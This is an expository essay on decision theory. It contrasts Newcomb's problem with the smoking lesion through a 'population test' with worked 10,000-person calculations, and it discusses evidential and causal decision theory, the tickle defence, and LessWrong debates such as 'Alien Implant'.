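# What if everyone chose differently? A population test for telling Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion

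## Two problems with the same structure and opposite intuitions

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In each, something the agent cares about a great deal depends on a fact that is already fixed when she chooses. She cannot change the fact, but her choice is evidence about it. Philosophers have argued over the two problems for more than forty years, largely because many people want to answer them differently, passing up a small gain in Newcomb's problem but taking one in the smoking lesion. One way to defend these answers is a population test, which compares how a population would fare if everyone followed one policy with how it would fare if everyone followed the other.

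### The boxes and the lesion

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. This version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The predictor has since left.

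*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the usual stipulations, which rule out several easy ways to avoid the problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. Nobody can alter the boxes after the prediction. The agent has ample time to think and is free, in the ordinary sense, to change her mind. She cares only about the money from this one episode, so she has no reason to build a reputation for later rounds. Nothing she knows about herself gives her reason to think the predictor is better or worse at predicting her choice than other people's.

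In the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent must decide whether to smoke, and she cannot find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted a hypothesis of this kind, with a gene in place of the lesion, to explain away the link between cigarettes and cancer.

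| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, good or bad | Opaque box full or empty | No lesion or lesion |
| Act that takes the small gain | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Act that forgoes it | Take one box | Abstain |
| Small sure gain | $1,000 in the transparent box | Smoking, worth $1,000 |
| Large prize | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Survival, worth $1,000,000 |
| Good state: forgo / take | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $990,000 / $991,000 on average |
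| Bad state: forgo / take | $0 / $1,000 | $10,000 / $11,000 on average |

The 99% describes a different link in each column. In Newcomb's problem, the link between the act and the hidden state is only 99% because the predictor is sometimes wrong. In the smoking lesion, the link between the hidden state and the prize is only 99% because a few people with the lesion survive and a few without it die. This difference doesn't affect the argument. *Counterfactuals*, an online essay, removes the noise by supposing a perfect predictor and a perfect correlation between smoking and cancer. Everyone who two-boxes or smokes then ends up with a small gain and a big loss.

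People react differently to the two problems, even though the problems have the same structure. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2% favored taking one. In the smoking lesion, almost everyone thinks it is wrong to advise the agent to abstain, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

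### Good news and good effects

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. For each act, the agent supposes that she has learned she will perform it, asks how likely each hidden state then is, and averages the payoffs:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* runs over the hidden states, u(a, s) is the payoff of the act in that state, and P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act. In Newcomb's problem the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so

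V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The calculations require only that the agent is not already certain what she will do, because a probability conditional on an act with zero probability is undefined.

The predictor can be far less accurate than this. One-boxing is better news whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Lewis's 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives this threshold. If the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of chooser, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Neal can therefore describe Newcomb problems that someone could actually stage, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns.

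Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from a question that people ordinarily ask when they weigh a serious decision: what would happen if I did this? The agent in front of the boxes has no influence over what is in them. Each hidden state therefore keeps its probability whichever act she considers:

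U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

If the opaque box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has $1,000 more. The agent can therefore tell, without knowing *p*, that two-boxing has the higher expected value. This simple formula works only when the act has no influence on the states listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several more general versions, which agree about Newcomb's problem. It describes V as a measure of how auspicious an act is and U as a measure of how effective it is.

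Two-boxing also *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Here it is better by $1,000 in both. Dominance reasoning can mislead when the acts affect the states. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, but this overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning therefore requires the states to be independent of the acts, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute between the two theories to the meaning of "independent". Causal theorists require causal independence, which the contents of the box have, so they accept the dominance argument for two-boxing. Evidential theorists reject it because they require probabilistic independence, which the contents lack, since a full box is much more likely given one-boxing.

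The same textbook argues for two-boxing with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so it is hard to see why she should act against it.

One-boxers answer that nearly all of them leave with a million, while nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, since it wasn't in the box when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. But he called the dispute a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its own reading of the one-boxers' wealth.

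The same two formulas apply to the smoking lesion. Suppose the agent takes smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining as a sure sign of its absence, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares model the evidential agent's beliefs. Under the evidential formula, abstaining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Abstaining would still rank higher if the lesion were only about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers. Under the causal formula, the chance of having the lesion is the same whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking is worth $1,000 more.

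Few people accept the evidential answer in this case. An agent who abstains gives up something she enjoys and gets no protection in return. She only avoids bad evidence about a condition she already has or lacks.

### Common causes and the tickle defence

A common cause produces two things and so makes them correlated, although neither causes the other. The lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If we know whether a person has the lesion, we learn nothing more about their risk of cancer from whether they smoke. With the lesion, smokers and abstainers both get cancer 99% of the time. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The agent's predisposition, a state of her mind before the prediction, leads to her choice and, because the predictor studies her, also to the contents of the box. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), the philosopher Ellery Eells thought that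 naive evidential reasoning goes wrong here because the reasoner starts from a common cause of the act and the state of the world and wrongly infers that the state of the world depends on the act.

Eells wanted to keep EDT but correct it, and his correction is a form of the tickle defence. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and an agent can notice that desire (the "tickle") before she decides. The desire is evidence that she has the lesion. Once she has noticed it, whether she smokes gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so smoking is $1,000 better by EDT's formula.

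The defence needs two assumptions, that the lesion works through desire and that the agent knows her own desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* reports a challenge to the first from Bas van Fraassen, who suggested a gene that affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does. Ahmed answers that the agent's real option is then to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The commentary accepts this answer but raises more serious doubts about the second assumption. An agent might reliably choose what is best by her actual beliefs and desires, as decision theory requires, while knowing very little about them. That seems right, although an agent who must decide whether to smoke with no idea how much she wants to is odd, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede to Eells that the problem is contrived when spelled out this way. Eells's original argument assumed, roughly, that the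 common cause accounts for the entire correlation between its effects. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend EDT without that assumption.

Even if the tickle defence succeeds, it does not help someone who hopes to one-box and smoke. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* points out that parallel reasoning leads Eells's agent to take both boxes. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she takes the extra $1,000. The defence therefore moves the evidential theorist from one-boxing and abstaining to two-boxing and smoking.

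### The demand for consistency

Gibbard and Harper argued, as Yudkowsky and Soares report it, that a rational agent must either one-box and abstain from smoking or two-box and smoke. The reason is that an evidential agent's probabilities for Newcomb's problem become her probabilities for the smoking lesion if we rename a predisposition to one-box "no lesion", a full box "alive" and taking both boxes "smoke". A causal theorist can reuse a model in the same way, because the act does not affect the hidden state in either problem. So an agent who considers only the probabilities of states given acts, or only what her acts cause, has no grounds for treating the two problems differently.

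Defenders of CDT use this parity to argue against one-boxing. They argue that abstaining from smoking is plainly irrational and that one-boxing has the same structure, so one-boxing is irrational too, even if it makes people richer. A one-boxer can accept the parity and abstain from smoking as well, but then has to defend an answer that almost nobody believes.

There is some reason to suspect that the renaming leaves out something important. Neal recommends two-boxing against any predictor who works from statistical patterns, but he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as some views of the mind hold, the chooser could not tell whether she was the original or the copy. Neal argues that CDT itself would then favour one box. The payoffs are the same in both versions, but the prediction comes to match the choice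 in different ways, which the table does not record.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who faced the two problems repeatedly would collect the most, on average, by one-boxing and smoking. The predictor foresees that she will leave the $1,000 behind and fills her box, and her risk of cancer is the same whether she smokes or not. Gibbard and Harper's claim rules out this agent. Is there a principled difference between a predictor and a lesion that would justify both choices, or is she being inconsistent and merely benefiting from it?

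## The test stated and worked through with numbers

We can look for a difference between the predictor and the lesion by considering many people instead of one. If everyone in a town were a committed one-boxer, the predictor would foresee it and fill nearly every box in town. If everyone in the town gave up smoking, the people with the lesion would still have it, and as many of them would die of cancer as before.

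### Where the idea comes from

This comparison came up in two arguments on LessWrong, an online forum. One was under "Hypothetical Paradoxes", which the user Psychohistorian posted on 19 September 2009 to argue that both problems rest on contradictory assumptions about free will. A commenter there proposed a stronger smoking lesion, in which a gene makes everyone who has it smoke and also gives them cancer. Anyone who abstains must then lack the gene, so the commenter thought this version was equivalent to Newcomb's problem. An opponent thought the story no longer made sense, because if everyone with the gene smokes and everyone who follows EDT abstains, we could rid a population of the gene by teaching everyone EDT.

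The opponent meant this as an absurdity, but the commenter accepted it and said that Newcomb's problem has the same oddity, since we could get the predictor to fill every box by teaching everyone a theory that recommends one-boxing. The opponent denied the parallel because the predictor examines how people decide, so a change in how they decide affects the prediction, while people inherit their genes without any such examination. The commenter answered that once someone is facing the boxes, she can no more change the prediction than she can change her genes.

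The comparison came up again under *Alien Implant*, a story that entirelyuseless posted on LessWrong on 3 March 2017. In the story, people have a black box in their brains with a dial that never moves. Those whose dial is in the first position smoke and die of cancer, and those whose dial is in the second position do neither. Scientists guess that the device either detects people's choices or determines them. According to entirelyuseless, abstaining is the winning move either way.

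A critic in the comments thought it mattered a great deal whether the device is a forecaster. The critic argued that if it is, and everyone stops smoking, nobody dies, just as everyone gets rich if everyone one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Without a forecaster, a fixed percentage of people have the dial in the fatal position, so the number of deaths cannot fall. The critic added that if one person could save herself by abstaining, somebody else would have to get cancer in her place to keep the number the same, and obviously nobody does. In reply, entirelyuseless said that the percentage might be different among people not yet born, which raises the question of who changes and when.

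### The definition

To state the test exactly, take a large population in which everyone faces the same problem once, with the same payoffs. For each policy, suppose that everyone follows it, work out what share of the population is in each hidden state, and average the payoffs:

W(π) = Σ P_π(s) × u(π, s)

Here π is a policy, u(π, s) is the payoff in state *s* of the act π prescribes, and P_π(s) is the share of people in state *s* when everyone follows π. By this test, the better policy is the one with the higher W.

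This formula differs from those for EDT and CDT only in its probabilities. An evidential agent might estimate hers from the people around her who have performed each act, and a causal agent uses the same probabilities for both acts. W uses the shares in two imaginary populations, one in which everyone forgoes the small gain and one in which everyone takes it. Neither has to look much like the actual population, where people do both.

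The small gain is the same for everyone who takes it, so which policy is better depends on how many people get the large prize under each. Forgoing the small gain is better if the share of people who get the prize is more than 0.1 percentage points higher when everyone forgoes the small gain than when everyone takes it. If the share is the same under both policies, taking the small gain is better by $1,000 per person.

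Adding up payoffs across a population raises two problems that don't arise for a single chooser. A million dollars for everyone might mostly push up prices. And if a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind and the next person pockets it, the population has lost nothing. *Newcomb's Problem*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, rules out both. Its predictor, an alien called Omega, adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses, so nobody's prize comes at other people's expense. The transparent box burns up if the chooser leaves it behind.

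### The smoking lesion with 10,000 people

Yudkowsky and Soares specify how often people with and without the lesion get cancer, but the test also needs a figure for how common the lesion is. To see what the correlation looks like before anyone changes policy, we need to know how strongly the lesion inclines people to smoke as well. Suppose that 20% of people have it, that 90% of them smoke, and that 10% of everyone else smokes. A population of 10,000 then looks like this:

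| | Smokers | Abstainers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Without the lesion | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |
| Expected cancer cases | 1,790 | 270 | 2,060 |
| Cancer rate | 68.8% | 3.6% | 20.6% |

Among smokers, for example, the 99% and 1% rates give 0.99 × 1,800 + 0.01 × 800 = 1,790 cancer cases.

Smoking looks much worse than abstaining in this table. Smokers are about nineteen times as likely as abstainers to get cancer, and they end up with about $312,500 on average, compared with about $963,500 for abstainers. An evidential agent who knew only that she belonged to this population would use these averages as the values of her two acts, so she would abstain.

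She might well know more about herself than that. In the discussion of *Alien Implant*, one commenter compared relying on such averages to preferring vanilla ice cream but ordering chocolate because the people who order chocolate enjoy it so much. Another replied that an agent following EDT doesn't have to reason this way. She uses the opinions she would actually have if she performed the act, and these may differ from the average for people who perform it. The population test doesn't depend on who is right, because it doesn't use the difference between smokers and abstainers in a mixed population.

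Now suppose that everyone abstains. The 1,800 smokers with the lesion join the abstainers, and they still have the lesion. There are 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 8,000 = 2,060 cases of cancer, the same as before, and 79.4% of people escape it. If everyone smokes instead, the 200 abstainers with the lesion join the smokers, and again there are 2,060 cases. So

W(abstain) = 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

W(smoke) = 0.794 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $795,000

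Abstainers had a low cancer rate because only 2.7% of them had the lesion, compared with 69% of smokers. When everyone abstains, the abstainers are the whole population, and 20% of them have the lesion. Their cancer rate therefore rises from 3.6% to 20.6%, although nobody's health has changed.

The particular figures don't matter much. If half the population had the lesion, universal abstention would be worth $500,000 per person and universal smoking $501,000. Any other share gives the same $1,000 gap, because the cancer rate is the same under both policies. How strongly the lesion inclines people to smoke affects only how misleading the mixed population is, not the result.

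### Newcomb's problem with 10,000 people

Suppose another 10,000 people face the boxes, and currently half of them one-box and half two-box. The predictor is correct for 99% of each group. It fills the opaque box for 4,950 of the 5,000 one-boxers and, by mistake, for 50 of the 5,000 two-boxers, for a total of 5,000 full boxes. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

If everyone one-boxes, and the predictor foresees this as reliably as before, it fills 9,900 boxes. If everyone two-boxes, it fills only 100. So

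W(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

W(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

In the smoking lesion, the gap between the two groups disappeared when everyone did the same thing, but in Newcomb's problem the full gap remains. A two-boxer who becomes a one-boxer along with everyone else does as well, on average, as the people who were one-boxers all along, because the predictor now fills her box too. The initial split between one-boxers and two-boxers makes no difference. If only one person in a hundred had been a one-boxer at first, universal one-boxing would still be worth $990,000 per person.

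One-boxing does better as long as the predictor is right about more than 50.05% of people, whichever policy they follow. This is the same threshold as for EDT.

### Which quantity stays fixed

These two calculations treat the population differently. In Newcomb's problem, the accuracy of the predictor stayed at 99% and the share of full boxes moved, from 50% to 99% or to 1%. In the smoking lesion, the share of people with the lesion stayed at 20%, and the correlation between having the lesion and smoking broke down. We could have done it the other way round in either problem, and the answer would have changed:

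| What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem: all one-box / all two-box | Smoking lesion: all abstain / all smoke |
|---|---|---|
| How reliably the act indicates the hidden state | $990,000 / $11,000 | $963,500 / $312,500 |
| The share of people in each hidden state | $500,000 / $501,000 | $794,000 / $795,000 |

The upper row favors forgoing the small gain in both problems, and the lower row favors taking it in both. EDT and CDT, respectively, give the same verdicts for an agent whose beliefs match the frequencies in the mixed population. The population test recommends one-boxing and smoking because it uses the upper row for Newcomb's problem and the lower row for the smoking lesion. The choice of row has to be based on something in the two stories, because choosing rows for the answers they give would only restate our intuitions in numbers, without giving a reason to treat the problems differently.

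Using the upper row for the smoking lesion would mean that 2.7% of people had the lesion if everyone abstained, and 69% if everyone smoked. Nothing in the story could make people's decisions about smoking lower the number of lesions in our population from 2,000 to about 270, or raise it to about 6,900. The critic of *Alien Implant* argued that if there is no forecaster, a snapshot of everyone alive today already shows who will die of cancer, and the same people will die if they all stop smoking at once.

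The correlation, by contrast, can easily fail to hold. In our population, 200 people with the lesion already abstain, so the lesion doesn't prevent abstaining, and universal abstention only requires the other 1,800 to do the same. Universal abstention is impossible in the stronger stories from LessWrong, where everyone with the gene or the fatal dial setting smokes. If 20% of people have such a gene, then exactly 20% smoke. The critic posed this difficulty as a dilemma. Either nobody can persuade these people to stop, and there is no point in trying, or somebody can, and the device is fallible and some people will give up smoking and die anyway.

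The commenter who defended the parallel in 2009 thought a perfect predictor causes the same problem, since someone whose choice has been perfectly predicted cannot choose anything else. This may be a fair comparison for a single chooser, but it isn't for a population, because a perfect predictor can be right about any mixture of choices. If 3% of people one-box, it fills 3% of the boxes, and if everyone one-boxes, it fills them all. But if a fixed share of people carry a gene that always makes them smoke, only one mixture is possible.

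In Newcomb's problem, the lower row is the one that is hard to fit to the story. If 5,000 boxes were full whatever people did, a predictor facing 10,000 one-boxers would be wrong about half of them, although the story describes it as highly reliable. But its track record alone doesn't rule that row out. Suppose that 99% of people have always two-boxed and that the predictor has forecast two-boxing every time. It has been right 99% of the time, but if everyone switched to one-boxing, it would be wrong about all of them and they would all get nothing.

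So the reason for keeping the accuracy fixed has to come from how the predictor works. On the LessWrong reference page, Omega has made 67 predictions without an error, perhaps using something like a brain scan. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, whereas a lesion does neither. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Occasional faults make this agreement less reliable but don't eliminate it.

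The comparison with a calculator suggests why the predictor's accuracy should survive a change of policy. A working calculator is just as reliable when everyone starts using it for a different sum, and a predictor that models each person should be just as reliable when those people become one-boxers. There is no obvious reason for its errors to become more common when everyone has the same policy. This is less clear for a predictor that relies on statistical cues, such as a chooser's age or profession, because these could stay the same while her policy changed.

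Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument about a single agent that supports the same choice of rows. In it, a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments. One would make her take a single box and takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction. The other would stop her from smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first because it gives her a much better chance of getting the million. She would turn down the second because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her chances of survival.

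Even someone who thinks two-boxing is rational once the boxes are full can accept this argument. She disagrees with the one-boxer about what to do at that point, but they agree that a policy adopted before the prediction affects what the predictor puts in the box. That is enough to justify using the upper row, provided that people adopt the policy early enough. If all 10,000 people became one-boxers after the predictor had left, 5,000 boxes would stay empty and the lower row would apply.

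### Where the policy sits

The two problems can also be distinguished by how a person's policy relates to the common cause. In Newcomb's problem the policy is the common cause, or a large part of it, while in the smoking lesion it is one of the things the lesion may influence. If a population adopts a new policy in Newcomb's problem, it changes the common cause, so the contents of the boxes change too. In the smoking lesion, a new policy changes only an effect of the lesion, so the cancer rate stays the same. The critic of *Alien Implant* explained the two problems in much this way.

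To apply the test, we therefore need to know how people came to have the lesion as well as the frequencies. The table of smokers and abstainers would look the same if a forecaster had given people the lesion because it expected them to smoke, and had made some mistakes. Then universal abstention would save a great many lives, and the upper row would be the right one.

The test also assumes that a person's policy could have been different while the lesion stayed the same. In the comments on *Alien Implant*, entirelyuseless rejected this assumption, replying that someone who isn't the kind of person to accept an argument for one-boxing didn't choose to be that way and can't change it, just as she didn't choose her dial setting and can't reset it. The commenter in 2009 had made a similar point by supposing that the gene determines which decision theory its carriers follow, or at least restricts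 them to theories that tell them to smoke.

The opponent in that exchange thought that this proved too much, because we could discredit any decision theory by supposing that the gene for following it also causes cancer. That is a good reason not to count such a story against EDT or CDT in particular, but it doesn't fix the calculation for the smoking lesion. If a gene did settle its carriers' policies, everyone could abstain only if nobody had the gene. The lower row, in which everyone abstains and the gene is as common as ever, would then describe a population that could not exist.

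## Who changes, when, and by what means

How a population would fare under a policy depends on what everyone does, when people adopted the policy, what made them adopt it, and who counts as "everyone". Changing any of the last three can reverse the result.

### Before or after the prediction

Suppose the predictor expects half of the 10,000 people facing the boxes to one-box. It fills 5,000 boxes and leaves. That evening a visiting speaker, whom the predictor did not foresee, converts the whole town to one-boxing. Half the boxes are full whatever people do, so the averages match the earlier calculation with a fixed share of full boxes: $500,000 for universal one-boxing and $501,000 for universal two-boxing. The late conversion is worst for the people who had planned to take both boxes, because they give up a sure $1,000 and nearly all of them find the opaque box empty.

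The table compares this with an early change. As before, the predictor is 99% accurate when it can take the new policy into account, and 20% of people have the lesion.

| When everyone changes | Newcomb's problem: all one-box / all two-box | Smoking lesion: all abstain / all smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, or before the lesion forms | $990,000 / $11,000 | $794,000 / $795,000 |
| Afterwards, and unforeseen | $500,000 / $501,000 | $794,000 / $795,000 |

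If the change comes late, the test gives the same answer in both problems, which is to take the small gain, so it no longer distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. In the smoking lesion, timing makes no difference. Even if the town adopted a policy for its children before conceiving them, 20% of the children would still have the lesion, because nothing in the story connects plans about smoking with how the lesion arises.

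A new policy might also spread gradually, reaching some people before the predictor examines them and others too late. Each person who switches to one-boxing in time adds $980,000 on average, since the predictor fills the $1 million box for 99% of early one-boxers and 1% of early two-boxers. When all 10,000 people one-box, the population gives up $10 million by leaving the $1,000 behind. Universal one-boxing therefore produces a higher total than universal two-boxing if at least 11 people change in time. The other 9,989 are each $1,000 worse off than if everyone had two-boxed.

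Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a general version of this threshold. It takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could promote a decision theory through education or regulation, and who judges each theory by the average payoff if everyone followed it. Followers of CDT take both boxes and, if the predictor is accurate enough, followers of EDT take one. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from EDT to CDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing, *x* the small sum and *z* the large one. Universal CDT does better than universal EDT if

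Δ < x / z

With our payoffs, x / z is 0.001. Δ is 0.98 if everyone changes early, and zero if everyone changes late and unforeseen.

The size of Δ depends on the evidence the predictor uses. Sjölander distinguishes facts that might influence a person's decision theory, such as age, sex and education, from facts that her decision theory might influence, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. A predictor that has only the first kind of evidence cannot adapt when a policy-maker imposes a new theory, however early that happens. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an extreme case where the prediction rests on the agent's genes and perhaps on the state of the universe at her birth. Committing to one box after she is born then has no causal effect on the prediction. The first row of the table applies only if people change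 before the predictor's evidence about them is fixed, which may be long before it fills the boxes.

A late change need not surprise the predictor. If it had known that the speaker was coming and how persuasive she was, it would have filled nearly every box before she arrived. Some philosophers doubt that late changes would let many choices escape a good predictor. Neal reports that Wolfgang Spohn thinks a person has already decided before the prediction, even if she has never considered the problem, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. He also dismisses a proposal to read decisions from brain activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the chooser is aware of them. A prediction that late would leave almost no time for a change of mind, but the problem is supposed to give her plenty of time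 to think.

### What makes everyone change

Whether the predictor can foresee a change depends on what causes it. One way to model a change is as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts its usual link to its causes. Sjölander represents the smoking lesion with a set of equations, one for each variable. Smoking depends on the lesion and other influences, and cancer depends on the lesion and, to keep the model general, on smoking. To intervene on smoking, we delete its equation and replace smoking with "abstains" in the others. The equation for the lesion doesn't change, so 20% of people still have the lesion.

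A backtracking counterfactual keeps the usual links between acts and their causes, and asks what earlier causes would have led to the supposed act. The term is Lewis's, and *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) applies the idea to Newcomb's problem. When a one-boxer says that the opaque box would have been empty if she had taken both, she means that in the nearest possible world where she takes both, the predictor foresaw it. Common causes are a standard source of such counterfactuals. Most people who abstain from smoking lack the lesion, so we could likewise say that if everyone had abstained, few people would have had it.

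According to *Contingent Free Choice*, the truth of such a statement depends on our assumptions about how possible worlds are arranged. This is a problem for someone who wants to one-box and smoke. If she backtracks when thinking about the boxes and intervenes when thinking about the lesion, she gets different answers only because she uses different methods.

She can use one method for both problems if she intervenes early, on people's policies instead of their acts. Sjölander's models allow this, because in them an agent's decision theory influences the prediction but not the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares also place the change further back than the act, at the output of the agent's decision procedure. But they link that output to the prediction through what they call subjunctive dependence, which need not be causal.

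| How everyone comes to act alike | Better policy in Newcomb's problem | Better policy in the smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention on acts | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
| An early intervention on policies | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
| Backtracking to the usual causes | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Abstaining, by about $651,000 |

Only an early intervention on policies supports both one-boxing and smoking. A two-boxer can reply that she is choosing an act, so the top row is the relevant one.

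An intervention also leaves out why people changed, which we would normally want to know. The blog post *Why would you do that?* discusses this difficulty for a single agent who has every reason to stay away from the edge of a cliff. If we suppose that she walks towards it, we can attribute this to a glitch in her brain or a change in her motives. After a glitch she would presumably turn round, feel disturbed and seek medical advice, which isn't what we have in mind when we ask how good it would be to go to the edge. The post considers allowing some chance of each explanation, but concludes that this only combines their problems.

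A whole town could also change in either way. If a twitch moved everyone's hand to a single box, a predictor that studies how people reason would not foresee it, and the result would be the same as for an intervention on acts. If an argument had convinced everyone to one-box, the predictor might well foresee this. Motives are harder to handle in the smoking lesion, because the lesion works by making people love smoking. If everyone in a town lost the desire to smoke, a health campaign might be responsible, or nobody there might have the lesion. Treating the change as an intervention rules out the second explanation by assumption.

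### The dial and the persuader

The argument under *Alien Implant* was largely about whether we are entitled to that stipulation. In that story, people smoke and die of cancer if the dial in their brain is in the first position, and do neither if it is in the second. The critic thought that universal abstention would save lives only if the device forecasts choices. In that case, the critic explained, our teaching people to abstain would affect their dials, because the device would have foreseen the teaching, but their abstaining would not.

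The story's author, entirelyuseless, replied that the people who can be persuaded to abstain already have their dials in the second position. Suppose 9,000 people out of 10,000 have that setting. If a campaign persuades 500 of them who were wavering, nobody else has to die in their place, contrary to what the critic had said, because those 500 were never going to die. The 1,000 people with the other setting will resist every argument. entirelyuseless didn't think this was far-fetched, since plenty of people, including the critic, stubbornly take two boxes or defend smoking in the lesion problem.

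The critic objected that nothing in the story lets anyone change a dial. In reply, entirelyuseless agreed that the dials of living people never move, but pointed out that new people are constantly being born and that their settings aren't specified in the story. Aliens might be transmitting the settings, and the people who argue against smoking might be cooperating with them. If everyone in a later generation abstained, it would follow that all their dials were in the second position.

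To cover the case where someone does persuade a person whose dial is in the first position, entirelyuseless added a character to Newcomb's problem. After Omega has filled the boxes and flown away, a "Super-Omega" whom Omega cannot predict reverses people's decisions. Someone who was going to take both boxes now takes one and finds it empty, and someone who was going to take one takes both and gets the million as well. A persuader who overrides a dial is like Super-Omega. If the persuader made all 10,000 people abstain, the same 1,000 would die. If Omega had filled 9,000 boxes and Super-Omega then made everyone one-box, 1,000 people would get nothing. So the two problems do agree about late, unforeseen changes.

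The critic accepted that the same people would die but still saw a difference, since people who become one-boxers before the prediction cause the predictor to fill their boxes, while nobody can affect a dial that doesn't forecast. This may be a reason to treat the cases differently, or it may only state that they are different. The later generation in which everyone abstains and nobody gets cancer doesn't help to decide, because both sides can explain it. The dials would be in the second position because people were going to abstain if the device were a forecaster, whereas people would abstain because of their dials' position if it controlled their choices.

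A trial could tell these explanations apart. Before the next generation received its implants, we could toss a coin for each of many towns and teach abstinence in those that got heads. If the devices forecast choices and the lessons work, the towns with lessons would have more dials in the second position than the others. If the devices control choices and the coin doesn't affect the settings, both groups of towns would have the same mix of dial settings. The lessons would then either fail with everyone whose dial was in the first position or produce abstainers who died anyway. We could run the same trial for Newcomb's problem by teaching one-boxing in half the towns before the predictor arrived, then counting the full boxes.

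So the critic does have an answer that treats both cases alike, which is that the same change, made at the same stage, has different results because the mechanisms differ. If the aliens adjust the dials to fit what people are going to learn, they are forecasters, and the critic already agreed that universal abstention would save lives in that case. But the story deliberately leaves the mechanism open, and until someone discovers it, the population test cannot determine which policy is better for the people in the story.

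The trial has to assign lessons rather than acts. In one of Neal's versions of the smoking lesion, researchers randomly assign people to smoke or abstain, enforce the assignment, and find no difference in cancer rates. If researchers forced people in Newcomb's problem to take one box or two after the predictor had left, they would find no difference in the contents of the boxes either.

The critic's answer also requires that teaching could succeed, which it couldn't if an infallible device controlled people's choices. The critic called such a device close to a logical impossibility. entirelyuseless asked whether a device with a correlation of 51% or 99% was also impossible, and at what correlation the impossibility began. For the population test, it begins only at 100%, because universal abstention remains possible with any weaker correlation.

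### Which links we can cut

In the essay *Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong approaches the same difficulty by asking how tightly the parts of each story are connected. Leong assumes a perfect predictor and a lesion that always leads to smoking, and asks why we readily imagine the prediction, but not the lesion, changing with the choice. Leong places the lesion outside the core of the brain, which it affects by sending hormones. We can imagine the hormones never arriving, which contradicts the story but is physically possible.

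The link between the brain and the decision is much tighter. It is hard to imagine someone's brain settling on two boxes while she decides on one. We could add a chip that receives the brain's output and makes the final choice, but that would hardly be the same problem.

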